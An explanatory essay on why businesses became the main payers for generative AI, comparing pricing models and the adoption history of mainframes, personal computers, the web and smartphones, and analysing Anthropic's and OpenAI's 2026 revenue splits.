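# Why businesses became the main buyers of generative AI, and what that implies for its adoption

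## Users, buyers and the claim that businesses came first

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other material on request. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released free to the public in November 2022. By early 2025, about 400 million people used ChatGPT every week. In *Power to the people*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described this as a reversal of the usual pattern, in which new technology reaches governments and companies before households. In Stratechery's *Enterprise Philosophy and the First Wave of AI*, the analyst Ben Thompson pointed instead to mainframes, which companies bought long before people had computers at home.

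Generative AI spread as a free consumer product, but companies now pay for most of it. An enterprise customer is an organisation of any size that buys AI for its own work or to build into its products. A consumer is a person who uses or buys AI for themselves, with no employer paying. In August 2026 OpenAI's finance chief told investors that the company earned more from enterprise customers than from consumers, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (2026). At Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the Claude models, enterprise customers supplied roughly 80 per cent of revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

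Businesses may have been the first buyers of generative AI, and everyone else may follow, but "first" has at least three meanings here. It can mean the earliest to use the technology, whether or not they paid, the earliest to pay, or the largest payer. The largest payer may be a latecomer with a big enough budget to outspend earlier buyers. Who came first may differ by meaning, and later sections test each one.

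A group's share of users can differ widely from its share of revenue. A firm that gives 200 workers an AI assistant at $30 each a month pays $6,000 a month, as much as 300 people with $20 monthly subscriptions. Free users bring in no revenue unless someone else pays to reach them.

### What went on sale, and when

OpenAI's first commercial product was an API, which it opened in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and get replies. This one gave access to GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. The API was meant for programmers, who had to build applications around GPT-3 before the general public could use it.

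The early customers fit that description. OpenAI (2020) named Algolia, which sells search software, the study app Quizlet and the discussion site Reddit. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* also named the legal research firm Casetext and the companion chatbot Replika, among others, and noted that access was free for the first two months. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). By March 2021 more than 300 applications used GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). AI Business' *GPT-3 milestone marks change of focus for text generation models* reported that most of that output went to commercial applications. Later in 2021 Microsoft began to offer GPT-3 through its own cloud for customers who wanted more security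 and tighter control over access than OpenAI's API gave them, according to Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*.

Some businesses were paying for generative AI before any mass consumer product existed. This is the best evidence for the claim that businesses came first, though it is weaker than it seems.

Businesses came first partly because almost nothing was on sale to households. OpenAI accepted only customers it had approved, and it reviewed each application built on its models before launch. It said at the time that it wanted revenue to pay for research and the ability to cut off anyone who misused the models, and that the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have operated them alone. A household willing to pay for a chatbot in 2020 could not have bought one from OpenAI. The order of sales therefore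 reflects what OpenAI chose to offer and is weak evidence of who wanted the technology more.

The term "developers" also covers people who are not working for a business. In March 2021 OpenAI counted tens of thousands of developers but only about 300 live applications, so at most a few percent of developers had one. The rest were presumably experimenting, some for an employer and some for their own amusement, and OpenAI's count does not separate the two groups.

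The products that came afterwards make the order harder still to read.

| Date | Product | Sold to | Price at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI's API | Approved developers and companies | Free for two months, then paid |
| June 2022 | GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types | Individual programmers | $10 a month |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone | Free |
| February 2023 | ChatGPT Plus | Individuals | $20 a month |
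| August 2023 | ChatGPT Enterprise | Organisations | Negotiated with each customer |
| November 2023 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and other office programs | Organisations | $30 a month for each worker |
| From February 2025 | Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code | Programmers and companies | By the amount used, or within a subscription |

Companies and developers were the first to pay for the API, but individuals could pay for ChatGPT Plus about six months before OpenAI had an enterprise version to sell. GitHub Copilot fits neither pattern. Its first subscribers paid as individuals, but the tool is mainly used to write software, and a great many of them did that for a living.

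### Ways of paying

The prices in the table come in different units, and the units affect who ends up paying most. The cost of inference underlies all of these prices. Inference means running a trained model to answer a request, whereas training is the much longer process of making the model. The amount of inference a request needs depends largely on how much text the model reads and writes.

Sellers measure that text in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. The 4.5 billion words a day of early 2021 were therefore about six billion tokens. As Thompson explains in Stratechery, a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. A long answer therefore takes more computing than a short one. Whether it also costs the customer more depends on how the customer is charged.

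Many users pay nothing. When a student asks the free version of ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis, OpenAI pays for the inference. Advertising can cover part of that cost. For example, a shoe shop might pay OpenAI to show an advertisement to people who ask ChatGPT about running. Forlini reported that OpenAI had signed up 100,000 advertisers by October 2026. Although the shoe shop is a business and its payments are revenue for OpenAI, it does not count as an enterprise customer because it is buying advertising rather than AI. Anthropic has no advertising income. Its revenue comes from metered use and subscriptions, as Rijo noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).

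A subscription is a fixed monthly fee that a person pays for a better service than the free one. A novelist with ChatGPT Plus, for example, pays $20 a month whether she drafts half a book that month or is on holiday. Anthropic's basic plan, Claude Pro, costs the same, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

A seat is a fixed-price subscription that an employer buys for one worker. A law firm that buys 200 seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot at $30 each a month owes $72,000 a year however much its lawyers use the assistant, and many of them may never open it. Thompson thought selling the seats would be much easier than getting employees to change how they work.

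Usage-based pricing has no fixed fee and charges for computing, normally by the token. Most customers who buy through an API pay this way. Suppose an insurer's software sends 100,000 customer letters to a model and asks for a draft reply to each. If a letter and its reply total 1,500 words, that is 2,000 tokens, or 200 million tokens for the batch. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the insurer owes $2,000. (In practice, providers usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads.) If twice as many letters arrive next month, the bill doubles.

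Agents have made this way of paying far more important. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a preview in February 2025, plans, writes, tests and corrects software. Claude Cowork, which followed in January 2026, reads files and operates ordinary office applications. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes both. At each step, an agent may have to read again much of what it has already read and done. An agent that takes 50 steps and uses 20,000 tokens at each step uses a million in total, which at the insurer's price costs $10 for one task, compared with two cents for the single letter.

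Spending on this scale can vary a great deal between customers. Workers on Anthropic's enterprise plan who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to a figure Rijo took from the company's stock market filing. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a consultant's claim that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story names neither the consultant nor the client, so the claim deserves some caution. But no company could run up such a bill by accident with seats, because at $30 each it would need nearly 17 million of them.

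A fixed subscription caps what one person spends, while usage-based pricing has no cap unless the customer sets one. This difference may help explain why the biggest spenders on generative AI need not be the first to pay for it or the largest group of users.

### The programmer who pays for herself

All of this depends on telling consumers from enterprise customers, which is often impossible. For example, a programmer at a bank might pay $20 a month for Claude Pro with her own card, then use it to plan a holiday on Sunday and to write the bank's software from Monday to Friday. She is a consumer if customers are classified by who pays, but mostly a business user if they are classified by what they use it for. People like her are usually called prosumers, meaning individuals who pay for an AI subscription personally but use it mainly for work.

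Now suppose the bank notices and agrees to reimburse her for the $20. Anthropic still receives the money from a personal card on a personal plan, and may have no way of knowing that the bank is paying. A few months later, the bank buys seats for her whole department and she cancels her own plan. She uses the same model for the same work as before, but Anthropic now counts her as part of an enterprise customer instead of as a consumer.

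She is not a marginal case, since Thompson observed that employees with initiative were already using other AI tools at work before Microsoft had a Copilot to sell their employers. Anthropic does not always separate the groups either. Its filing counts more than 11,900 "organisations and prosumers" that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). Few individuals can be spending that much, but the count does not show how many are.

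Sellers sometimes set prices by how much computing a customer is likely to use, rather than by the kind of customer. Under a change that Anthropic announced for June 2026, a programmer's monthly subscription would still cover instructions she typed to Claude Code herself, but automated jobs she left running would draw on a separate credit at API prices.

Consumer spending can also fund business purchases of AI. If a student pays Quizlet for help with revision, and Quizlet pays OpenAI for the model that provides it, OpenAI has made an enterprise sale, even though the user is a consumer and the money may well have come from her parents. Several of the companies that tried the API in 2020 sold to the public in this way, so even the earliest business purchases may have depended partly on what consumers would pay.

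A company's split between enterprise and consumer revenue therefore reflects who signed the contract. The enterprise share may rise because firms have given new work to AI, or because employers have taken over bills their staff were already paying.

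## Who adopted computers, the internet and smartphones first

People who find the spread of generative AI surprising disagree about who usually adopts a new technology first. Some share Karpathy's view that organisations do, and are surprised by how many people used ChatGPT before their employers bought anything like it. Others think consumers do, as they did with the web and the iPhone, and are surprised that companies now pay for most of the AI sold.

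### Two opposed histories

In April 2025 Karpathy listed electricity, cryptography, computers, flight, the internet and GPS as technologies that reached individuals last. He argues that new technologies tend to be scarce, expensive and hard to use without training. An army or a large company can pay for the equipment and hire specialists to run it, while a household has to wait until the technology is cheap and simple.

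Nobody had to wait for language models. Karpathy thinks they also help individuals more than organisations, because they can answer questions on almost any subject, but not as reliably as an expert. A tenant with no legal training can use one to understand a lease that she could not have understood alone. A company with its own lawyers only gets its legal work done a little faster. The company also has to connect the model to old software, satisfy regulators and protect private data, and it can tolerate fewer mistakes than an individual can. Large organisations change slowly because they have to retrain staff and settle disputes between departments.

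Much of this comes from company size and would not trouble a small business. In Andreessen and Halperin's *How Marc Andreessen Actually Uses AI* (2025), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that small bakeries were ahead of Fortune 500 companies in adopting AI. A bakery that buys AI is an enterprise customer, but it has no legal department to consult and probably no thirty-year-old software to connect. Karpathy's contrast between individuals and organisations is therefore partly between small and large buyers.

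When he wrote, a billionaire got the same ChatGPT as everyone else, but Karpathy expected large organisations to pull ahead once money could buy a much better one. Agents have since let buyers use far more computing on a single task, so the reversal he described may not last.

The belief that consumers normally adopt technology first comes largely from the web, which The Business Engineer, a newsletter about technology companies, considers an anomaly. Thompson offers another explanation in Stratechery, writing that popular histories of technology usually begin with the personal computer because it was the first high-tech device most people used. Histories that begin there leave out the earlier mainframes.

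### Mainframes

The US government bought UNIVAC I, one of the earliest mainframes on general sale. A mainframe is a large central computer that many people in an organisation share. UNIVAC's designers had proposed to the Census Bureau in 1946 a machine for tabulating statistics, according to the Computer History Museum's *UNIVAC*. The Bureau signed a contract in 1951 and used the computer for part of the 1950 population census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *UNIVAC I*. General Electric became the first commercial customer in 1954 and wanted the machine for payroll and budget analysis, according to the Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business*. A UNIVAC cost about a million dollars, and only 46 were in place within six years.

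Ordinary companies began to use computers when prices fell. In 1959 IBM introduced the 1401, which it leased from $2,500 a month when comparably equipped computers cost $10,000. Three accounting machines and a calculator also rented for about $2,500, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM1401 FactSheet*. Companies could therefore compare the computer with equipment they already rented for the same work. Many customers needed more than the basic version, and a typical system cost $6,500 a month. By the mid-1960s the 1401 and related models made up about half of all the computers in the world.

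IBM charged partly by use, much as AI companies now do. According to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Rental Practice*, the monthly rent covered 176 hours, or one shift per working day, and customers paid extra for any further hours recorded on the meter. The lowest rent worked out to about $14 an hour. A household could hardly have afforded that, and probably wouldn't have wanted a machine that weighed at least two tons.

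The companies mostly wanted to run their accounts more efficiently. Thompson illustrates this with photographs of bank bookkeepers from 1908, 1936 and 1970, in which the work changes surprisingly little. By 1970, Bank of America was well on the way to moving its bookkeeping to computers, and most large American companies soon did the same. Managers got faster and more accurate reports, and no longer needed the clerks who had done the work by hand.

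Thompson thinks it was critical that adopting computers did not depend on ordinary employees changing how they worked. An executive who wanted a computer to do the payroll had to find the money and get through the installation, but she did not have to persuade 50 payroll clerks to embrace computing, since most of them would not be using the computer.

### Personal computers

Hobbyists were the first to buy personal computers, followed by offices and then most homes. The small microprocessor-based machines of the early 1970s were mainly for electronics and computer enthusiasts, according to Kominski's Census Bureau report, *Computer Use in the United States* (1988). Apple sold its first computer in 1976 as a bare circuit board. The Apple II, released a year later, had a case, but buyers had to connect their own television. PYMNTS's *Gen AI* instead has personal computers starting in corporate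 offices before they reached homes.

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, brought personal computers into offices after it went on sale in 1979. Dan Bricklin had the idea for it during a lecture at Harvard Business School. Before VisiCalc, a sales manager might have spent all afternoon working out by hand how profits would change if prices rose by 5 per cent and sales fell by 3 per cent. The question was too small to justify a team of clerks or time on the company's mainframe. With VisiCalc, she could change two numbers and read off the answer. Many customers bought an Apple just to run it, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software*.

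*The Consumerization of Corporate IT*, a strategy+business article by two IT consultants, describes the early 1980s as a quiet rebellion in which workers bought personal computers without involving the IT department, and executives worried about losing central control of information. Some of those workers presumably paid for the machines themselves, while others used a departmental budget. AI revenue is hard to classify today because it comes from the same mix of prosumers, who pay for their own work tools, and enterprise customers.

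Thompson argues that spreadsheets, unlike payroll software, need users with initiative. A mainframe could produce the monthly payroll whether or not office workers liked computers, but VisiCalc was useful only once someone, such as a sales manager, thought of a question to ask. In his view, most corporate employees in the 1980s used computers only if they had to, and this changed with a later generation that had grown up with computers.

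The Census Bureau began asking Americans about computers in 1984. *Computer Use in the United States* (Newburger, 1999) compared the answers from four surveys.

| Year | Households with a computer | Employed adults who used a computer at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% | 24.6% |
| 1989 | 15.0% | 36.8% |
| 1993 | 22.8% | 45.8% |
| 1997 | 36.6% | 49.8% |

In 1984, about three times as many adults used a computer at work (24.2 million) as at home (7.8 million). By 1997 the numbers were closer, with 63.9 million using one at work and 56.4 million at home. Most households didn't have a computer until around 2000, according to InternetNews' *Computer, Net Access Standard for Many Americans*.

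Computer use at work was therefore well ahead of use at home for most of this period, but the 1984 figure covers every kind of computer. It includes bank tellers and data-entry clerks, many of whom were probably using terminals connected to a mainframe. These workers had not chosen or paid for the computers they used. Kominski also noted that nobody knew how many of the personal computers sold by then had gone to homes and how many to offices. The census figures are therefore good evidence of where adults used computers, but not of who first bought personal computers.

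Many households that did buy a computer in those years were not sure what to do with it. Only about half of the adults who had one at home in 1984 used it at all. In Kominski's survey, 59 per cent of those users said they were learning how to use it, 45 per cent played video games, 40 per cent kept household records and 37 per cent did work for their jobs. That last group was almost 2.9 million people, which suggests that even the home market depended partly on what people did for a living.

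Income mattered at least as much. In 1984, about 23 per cent of households with incomes of $50,000 or more had a computer, compared with less than 2 per cent of those with incomes under $10,000. A personal computer was much cheaper than a mainframe, but each household had to buy a whole machine.

### The internet

Who adopted the internet first depends on which starting date is used. It grew out of research networks that the American government funded from the late 1960s, and for about 25 years its users were mostly researchers, students and technical staff. That fits Karpathy's pattern, at least for government. The web the general public remembers dates from the mid-1990s, when commercial services spread and households started to connect.

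By 1997 more adults used the internet at home than at work. Newburger found that 28.0 million used it at home and 21.3 million at work, with some people doing both. Yet the same survey found that more adults used a computer at work than at home. Millions of office workers had a computer on their desks but did not go online with it, while a family that had bought a computer for other reasons could add the internet for the price of a modem and a monthly subscription. The Census Bureau had not asked about the internet before, so we can't tell from its figures whether work had been ahead in, say, 1994.

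Households paid for internet access, but most of what they found online was free. A news site with a million readers could send its front page to one more for a tiny fraction of a cent, and advertisers covered much of the cost of producing it. Because each additional user cost so little to serve, sellers could offer free access without knowing in advance who would pay.

Even then, many consumers shopped online using computers and connections that their employers paid for. Retailers gave Cyber Monday its name in 2005, according to PYMNTS, because so many people shopped from their work computers on the Monday after Thanksgiving. As late as 2007, fewer than half of American households had a fast connection.

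### Smartphones

Whether businesses or consumers adopted smartphones first depends on the phone. BlackBerry, a handheld device for reading email, started in companies and then became popular with consumers, while the iPhone, which Apple launched in 2007, spread from consumers to companies. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, described both in 2008, just after Apple announced that the iPhone would connect to Microsoft Exchange, the email system many companies used. Apple hoped that people who had bought an iPhone for themselves would take it to work and ask their employers to support it.

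That seems to have worked. The share of Fortune 100 companies with iPhones rose from zero to 80 per cent between June 2008 and June 2010, according to a book excerpt in iPhone Life. The figure counts companies, not phones, so a bank trying out 30 iPhones counts as much as one that had bought 30,000. Still, large companies do not usually take up anything this quickly, and cases like this one are exceptions to Karpathy's point about their inertia.

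The iPhone is also evidence that consumers can lead the adoption of a product that isn't nearly free. Each customer had to buy an expensive handset and sign a contract with a phone company. It took until 2013, six years after the launch, for more than half of Americans to have a smartphone. Once people had paid for their phones, an app maker could supply its app to another million of them at almost no cost, because it had to buy far fewer than a million more devices.

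### Technology that employees brought to work

The iPhone became the best-known example of the consumerization of IT, in which employees bring technology from their private lives into the workplace. Douglas Neal and John Taylor of the Leading Edge Forum, a research group within the IT company CSC, began using the term in 2001 and published their first known paper on it in June 2004, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Dell later quoted their tenet: "Individuals, not IT organizations, are fuelling the next wave of IT adoption."

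In the 2004 paper, which Thompson quotes, Neal and Taylor also argued that IT departments had treated employees like children and should instead treat them as consumers and offer them a choice of easy-to-use products. Thompson describes two changes since the 1980s. Employees had grown up with computers and expected the ones at work to behave like the ones at home, and manufacturers sold so many devices to consumers that new ideas now tended to appear in consumer products.

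In October 2005 the research firm Gartner forecast that most of the new technologies companies would adopt between 2007 and 2012 would have roots in consumer applications (Beasty, 2005, *Consumer Technology's Influence on IT*). Its reason was that large-scale production had drawn suppliers towards the consumer market. The chip industry gives this some support. Intel's chief executive said in 2007 that consumers had overtaken IT departments and government as users of semiconductors three years earlier, according to strategy+business.

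Software spread through companies in a similar way. Salesforce, founded in 1999, sold programs that ran over the internet, so customers could subscribe without a long and painful installation. Thompson observes that many such products grew by word of mouth in the decade or so before 2024. A team leader could buy one with a credit card, or use a free version if there was one. The company might sign a contract later, when half of its staff were already using the product.

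Employers could save money by going along with this. The semiconductor company Avago moved to Google's email and office programs at $50 per user a year and cut its annual IT costs by $1.6 million, strategy+business reported. Wharton professor Christian Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that technology had become so cheap that sellers found it hard to charge companies and consumers different prices. That may have been true of phones and email accounts, but AI companies have found ways to charge the two groups very differently.

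Consumerization went less far than its supporters expected. *How Consumerization Drives Innovation*, a report by Forrester, another research firm, cites a 2011 Forrester survey in which 35 per cent of information workers used personal technology for work. About two thirds were still using only what their employers provided. Many employers also resisted. In a Gartner survey cited by Knowledge at Wharton, 36 per cent of companies blocked Facebook at work, even though 80 per cent called social networking important to their business.

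The people who made consumerization famous described it as a change from an earlier period in which companies led. In 2006 Gartner's Steve Prentice divided the digital age into two 30-year periods, starting with the personal computer in 1980 (Insurance-Canada.ca, *Gartner Presents 10 Year Scenario for Information Technology, Business and Society*, 2006). He said that technology had gone mainly into companies in the first period and would reach every individual in the second. Andrea Matwyshyn of Wharton told Knowledge at Wharton that innovation had happened in corporations until consumer technology became dominant in the mid-1990s, more than ten years before Prentice's date for the change. She expected the lead to keep moving back and forth.

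Thompson uses consumerization as one possible model for AI and thinks it describes what had happened by 2024, though he expects the next stage to look more like the mainframe era. AI use already shows signs of spreading from work to home, the opposite of what Neal and Taylor would have expected. In a survey for PYMNTS's *The Enterprise Gives AI Models a Path to Consumer Loyalty* (2026), the AI that people encountered at work helped determine which AI tools they used in their private lives.

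### The waves compared

The table compares these cases with one another and with generative AI. Its last column describes marginal cost, here meaning the cost of serving one more user or request.

| Wave | First users | First payers | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes, from 1951 | Government statisticians, then company back offices | Government, then companies | High: at least $14 an hour on an IBM 1401 |
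| Personal computers, from the 1970s | Hobbyists, then office workers, then most homes | Hobbyists, then employees and employers | Another machine for each user |
| The early internet, from the late 1960s | Researchers | Government and universities | Another connection and a share of costly equipment |
| The web, from about 1995 | Households and office workers, with homes ahead by 1997 | Households for access, advertisers for many sites | Almost nothing for one more visitor |
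| BlackBerry | Company staff | Employers | Another handset and phone contract |
| iPhone and its apps, from 2007 | Consumers | Consumers | Another handset and contract, then almost nothing for an app |
| Cloud software, from 1999 | Teams and individual employees | Teams and employees, often after a free version | Almost nothing for one more user |
| Generative AI, from 2020 | Developers and companies, then the public from 2022 | Developers and companies | Some computing for every answer |

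Consumers clearly led in only a few of these rows, so "consumers first" is a poor description of computing as a whole. It fits the period from about 1995 to 2015 reasonably well. Apart from the hobbyists, the rows where consumers led are web and mobile services from those two decades. Cloud software also qualifies if an employee paying with her own credit card counts as a consumer. Each additional user of these services cost the seller almost nothing.

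Low marginal cost probably helped to produce that order. Thompson mentions a New York bank that in 1936 offered checking accounts with no minimum balance and charged customers a small fee for each entry. Every entry meant more work for a bookkeeper, and the bank had to hire more staff, so it could not have offered the accounts to everyone for free and worked out later how to make money from them. A search engine in 2005 could do that because each additional search cost so little to provide. When costs are that low, a seller can give the product to millions of people who would never pay for it and make money from advertisers or from the few who will pay.

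This explains how a product reaches a very large public before companies adopt it, but not every case in which consumers came first. Hobbyists bought circuit boards at full price because they enjoyed them, and iPhone buyers paid a lot for their phones. Consumers can adopt an expensive product before companies do if they want it enough, but the seller then reaches only those who can afford it. In 1984, one household in twelve had a computer.

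Karpathy is therefore closer to the truth about the years before 1995, although the pattern was less regular than he makes it sound. Computers are one of his examples, but hobbyists bought the Apple I without armies or corporations buying it first. Generative AI fits neither history well. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the public for free, as web companies had offered their services, but somebody has to pay for the computing behind each answer, just as somebody had to pay for each hour on a mainframe.

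Seven past cases cannot prove much about an eighth, and these seven are not independent. Cloud software and iPhone apps both relied on the web, and all seven relied on chips that earlier buyers of computers had helped to pay for. The results also depend on where each wave is taken to start. If the web is treated as a late stage of the internet, and the iPhone as a late stage of the smartphone, then government researchers and BlackBerry users came first, and two of the best examples of consumers leading no longer count. The evidence does not settle which starting points to use. The table also leaves out products that failed, whether consumers or companies tried them first, and nearly all of the figures behind it are American.

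Marginal cost changed between 1960 and 2010, but computers also became smaller and easier to use, incomes rose, and a generation grew up that learned to type without an employer's training. Any of these changes could have helped consumers adopt new technology before businesses did, and there are too few cases to separate their effects.

The order of adoption does not show that one group caused another to follow. In 1997, 82.5 per cent of American adults who had a computer at home and used one at work also used their home computer, compared with 70.9 per cent of all adults with a home computer. They may have learned to use computers at the office, or people with office jobs may have been more likely to use computers anyway.

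## Who pays the AI companies, by their own accounts

Records of who pays for generative AI are better than those for early personal computers, because an American company must publish a prospectus describing its finances before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results a week later.

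OpenAI has put off going public until 2027, so its figures come from interviews and calls with investors. They deserve somewhat less trust than the figures in Anthropic's prospectus, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. OpenAI was also raising money when its executives gave the most recent figures.

### Anthropic's customers

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue was then $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, though these later results are unaudited.

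Most of this money comes from usage-based pricing. In the first nine months of 2026, usage supplied $26.3 billion, or 79 per cent of revenue, and subscriptions supplied $6.9 billion, or 21 per cent, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. In 2025 subscriptions brought in $789 million, or 17 per cent, according to *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese report by 金融界 on a draft of the prospectus. Subscriptions have therefore grown a little faster than usage, even though agents have pushed up usage bills. Anthropic still expects usage to supply the great majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future.

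A small number of customers provide most of Anthropic's revenue. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900 between September 2025 and September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). By Sacra's figures, these customers paid $26.1 billion over the twelve months, or 74 per cent of the total, an average of about $2.2 million each.

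The number of large customers can grow without Anthropic gaining any new customers. A software company that spent $30,000 on Claude one year and $150,000 the next joins the 11,900. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which suggests that many companies have increased their spending in this way.

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago. It includes the revenue lost when customers leave but excludes revenue from new ones. At 900 per cent, a group that paid $10 million a year ago now pays $90 million. Anthropic leaves individual plans out of the calculation, so the figure doesn't show whether consumers are also spending more.

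Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times what it was a year earlier. If existing customers were paying about nine times as much, they probably account for most of that growth. Anthropic has grown mainly because companies that already used Claude found much more for it to do.

Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, after rising by 144 per cent in the quarter before. Price rises do not explain the increase, because price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million over the same period, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

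Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. That was about $8.3 billion, more than all of its subscribers paid combined. Many of the largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave or cut their spending at any time, according to 金融界. Sacra reports that one customer, Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released its own legal product.

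### How much of it comes from consumers

Subscriptions account for about 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, but that figure should not be read as the consumer share, because the split between subscriptions and usage does not match the split between consumers and enterprises.

Subscription revenue includes seats as well as individual plans. A standard seat on Anthropic's Team plan costs $20 to $25 a month, about the same as Claude Pro. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. If it paid $20 a month for each of them, it would add about $113 million a year to subscription revenue without a single consumer being involved. (Deloitte has presumably negotiated its own price.)

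Usage-based revenue also includes both consumers and businesses. A student who pays $12 for the tokens her chess program uses is a consumer, but her payment counts as usage revenue. The same is true of a novelist with Claude Pro who pays extra after exceeding her monthly limit. A large company can contribute to both subscription and usage revenue, since Anthropic's standard enterprise plan charges a fee for each seat and bills tokens separately.

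The customer counts give a better upper limit on the consumer share. Customers who spend at least $100,000 a year supply 74 per cent of revenue, and nearly all of them must be organisations. The other 26 per cent comes from consumers and smaller organisations. Consumers therefore supply at most about a quarter of revenue, and probably a good deal less, because that group must also include thousands of small firms.

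Sacra puts the number of smaller customers at about 40 million. They paid about $9.2 billion over the twelve months, an average of roughly $230 each. This average may well be close to the $240 annual cost of Claude Pro only by coincidence, because many of these customers had probably been paying for only a few months, while others were small businesses with bills in the tens of thousands of dollars.

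Morningstar's earlier estimate that enterprise customers supplied roughly 80 per cent of revenue fits these limits. It is a different measure from the 79 per cent of revenue that comes from usage, which describes how customers paid rather than who they were.

Sales through cloud companies also suggest that businesses are the main buyers. Amazon and Google, which rent computing to other businesses, also sell access to Claude. According to 金融界, these sales came to $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11 per cent in 2023 and 32 per cent in 2024. Nolan's figure for 2026, which includes sales through Microsoft, is still nearly half. Most of these buyers are companies that already pay Amazon or Google for other services and can add Claude to the same bill, though hobbyists can open cloud accounts too.

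### OpenAI's change of customers

Developers and companies supplied nearly all of OpenAI's revenue before ChatGPT Plus launched in February 2023. By early 2026 consumers supplied about 60 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had expected enterprise revenue to catch up with consumer revenue at the end of the year, but in August she told shareholders that it had already moved ahead.

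Friar described the split a little differently in November, saying that enterprise and consumer customers now supplied about half of revenue each, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破* (2026). Third-quarter revenue had passed $10 billion for the first time. Enterprise revenue had doubled since the second quarter, while consumer revenue had risen by 20 per cent.

If enterprise customers and consumers each paid OpenAI $5 billion in the third quarter, these figures imply that enterprise customers paid about $2.5 billion in the second and consumers about $4.2 billion. The total of $6.7 billion is consistent with the growth of nearly 50 per cent reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). On these estimates, enterprise customers supplied only about 37 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in the spring, no more than at the start of the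 year, and their share rose to half within a few months.

That makes Friar's August statement surprising, because it came only halfway through the quarter. She may have been describing the latest few weeks. On 4 November, less than a week before Friar called the split about even, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also put the enterprise share at more than half. If consumers were ahead in July and enterprise customers in September, the quarter could come out level, and all three statements could be roughly right. In any case, the lead is small, and one good quarter for ChatGPT subscriptions could reverse it.

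Friar credited the growth to coding and cybersecurity products and to Dots, OpenAI's platform for running agents inside companies. Products for small and medium-sized businesses also had their best quarter in a year and a half. OpenAI's enterprise customers therefore include smaller companies, which slightly supports Andreessen's claim about small bakeries.

OpenAI's consumer business was also still growing. It had more than 100 million paying subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users, so about 8 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying. The share of all users who pay is probably lower, since many people use ChatGPT less than once a week and few of them are likely to pay.

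Consumer revenue of $5 billion a quarter works out to about $17 a month per subscriber, or about $1.40 a month per weekly ChatGPT user. If OpenAI counts advertising as consumer revenue, users pay less on average than these figures, because part of the $5 billion comes from advertisers.

### Why the annualised figures disagree

News reports often compare AI companies by annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. For a fast-growing company, this figure can be far more than it has earned in any actual year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $9 billion by the end of 2025, but the company earned about half that during the year.

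Estimates of Anthropic's yearly revenue depend heavily on the period used. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, yet the company reported annualised revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). These figures can both be right because they cover different periods. Anthropic multiplies its usage-based sales from the last 28 days by 13, then adds twelve times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes. For example, if usage-based sales were $5 billion over four weeks and subscriptions were $1.3 billion a month, annualised revenue would be $65 billion plus $15.6 billion, or $80.6 billion. The October figure is therefore based only on recent sales, and a slow July would not lower it.

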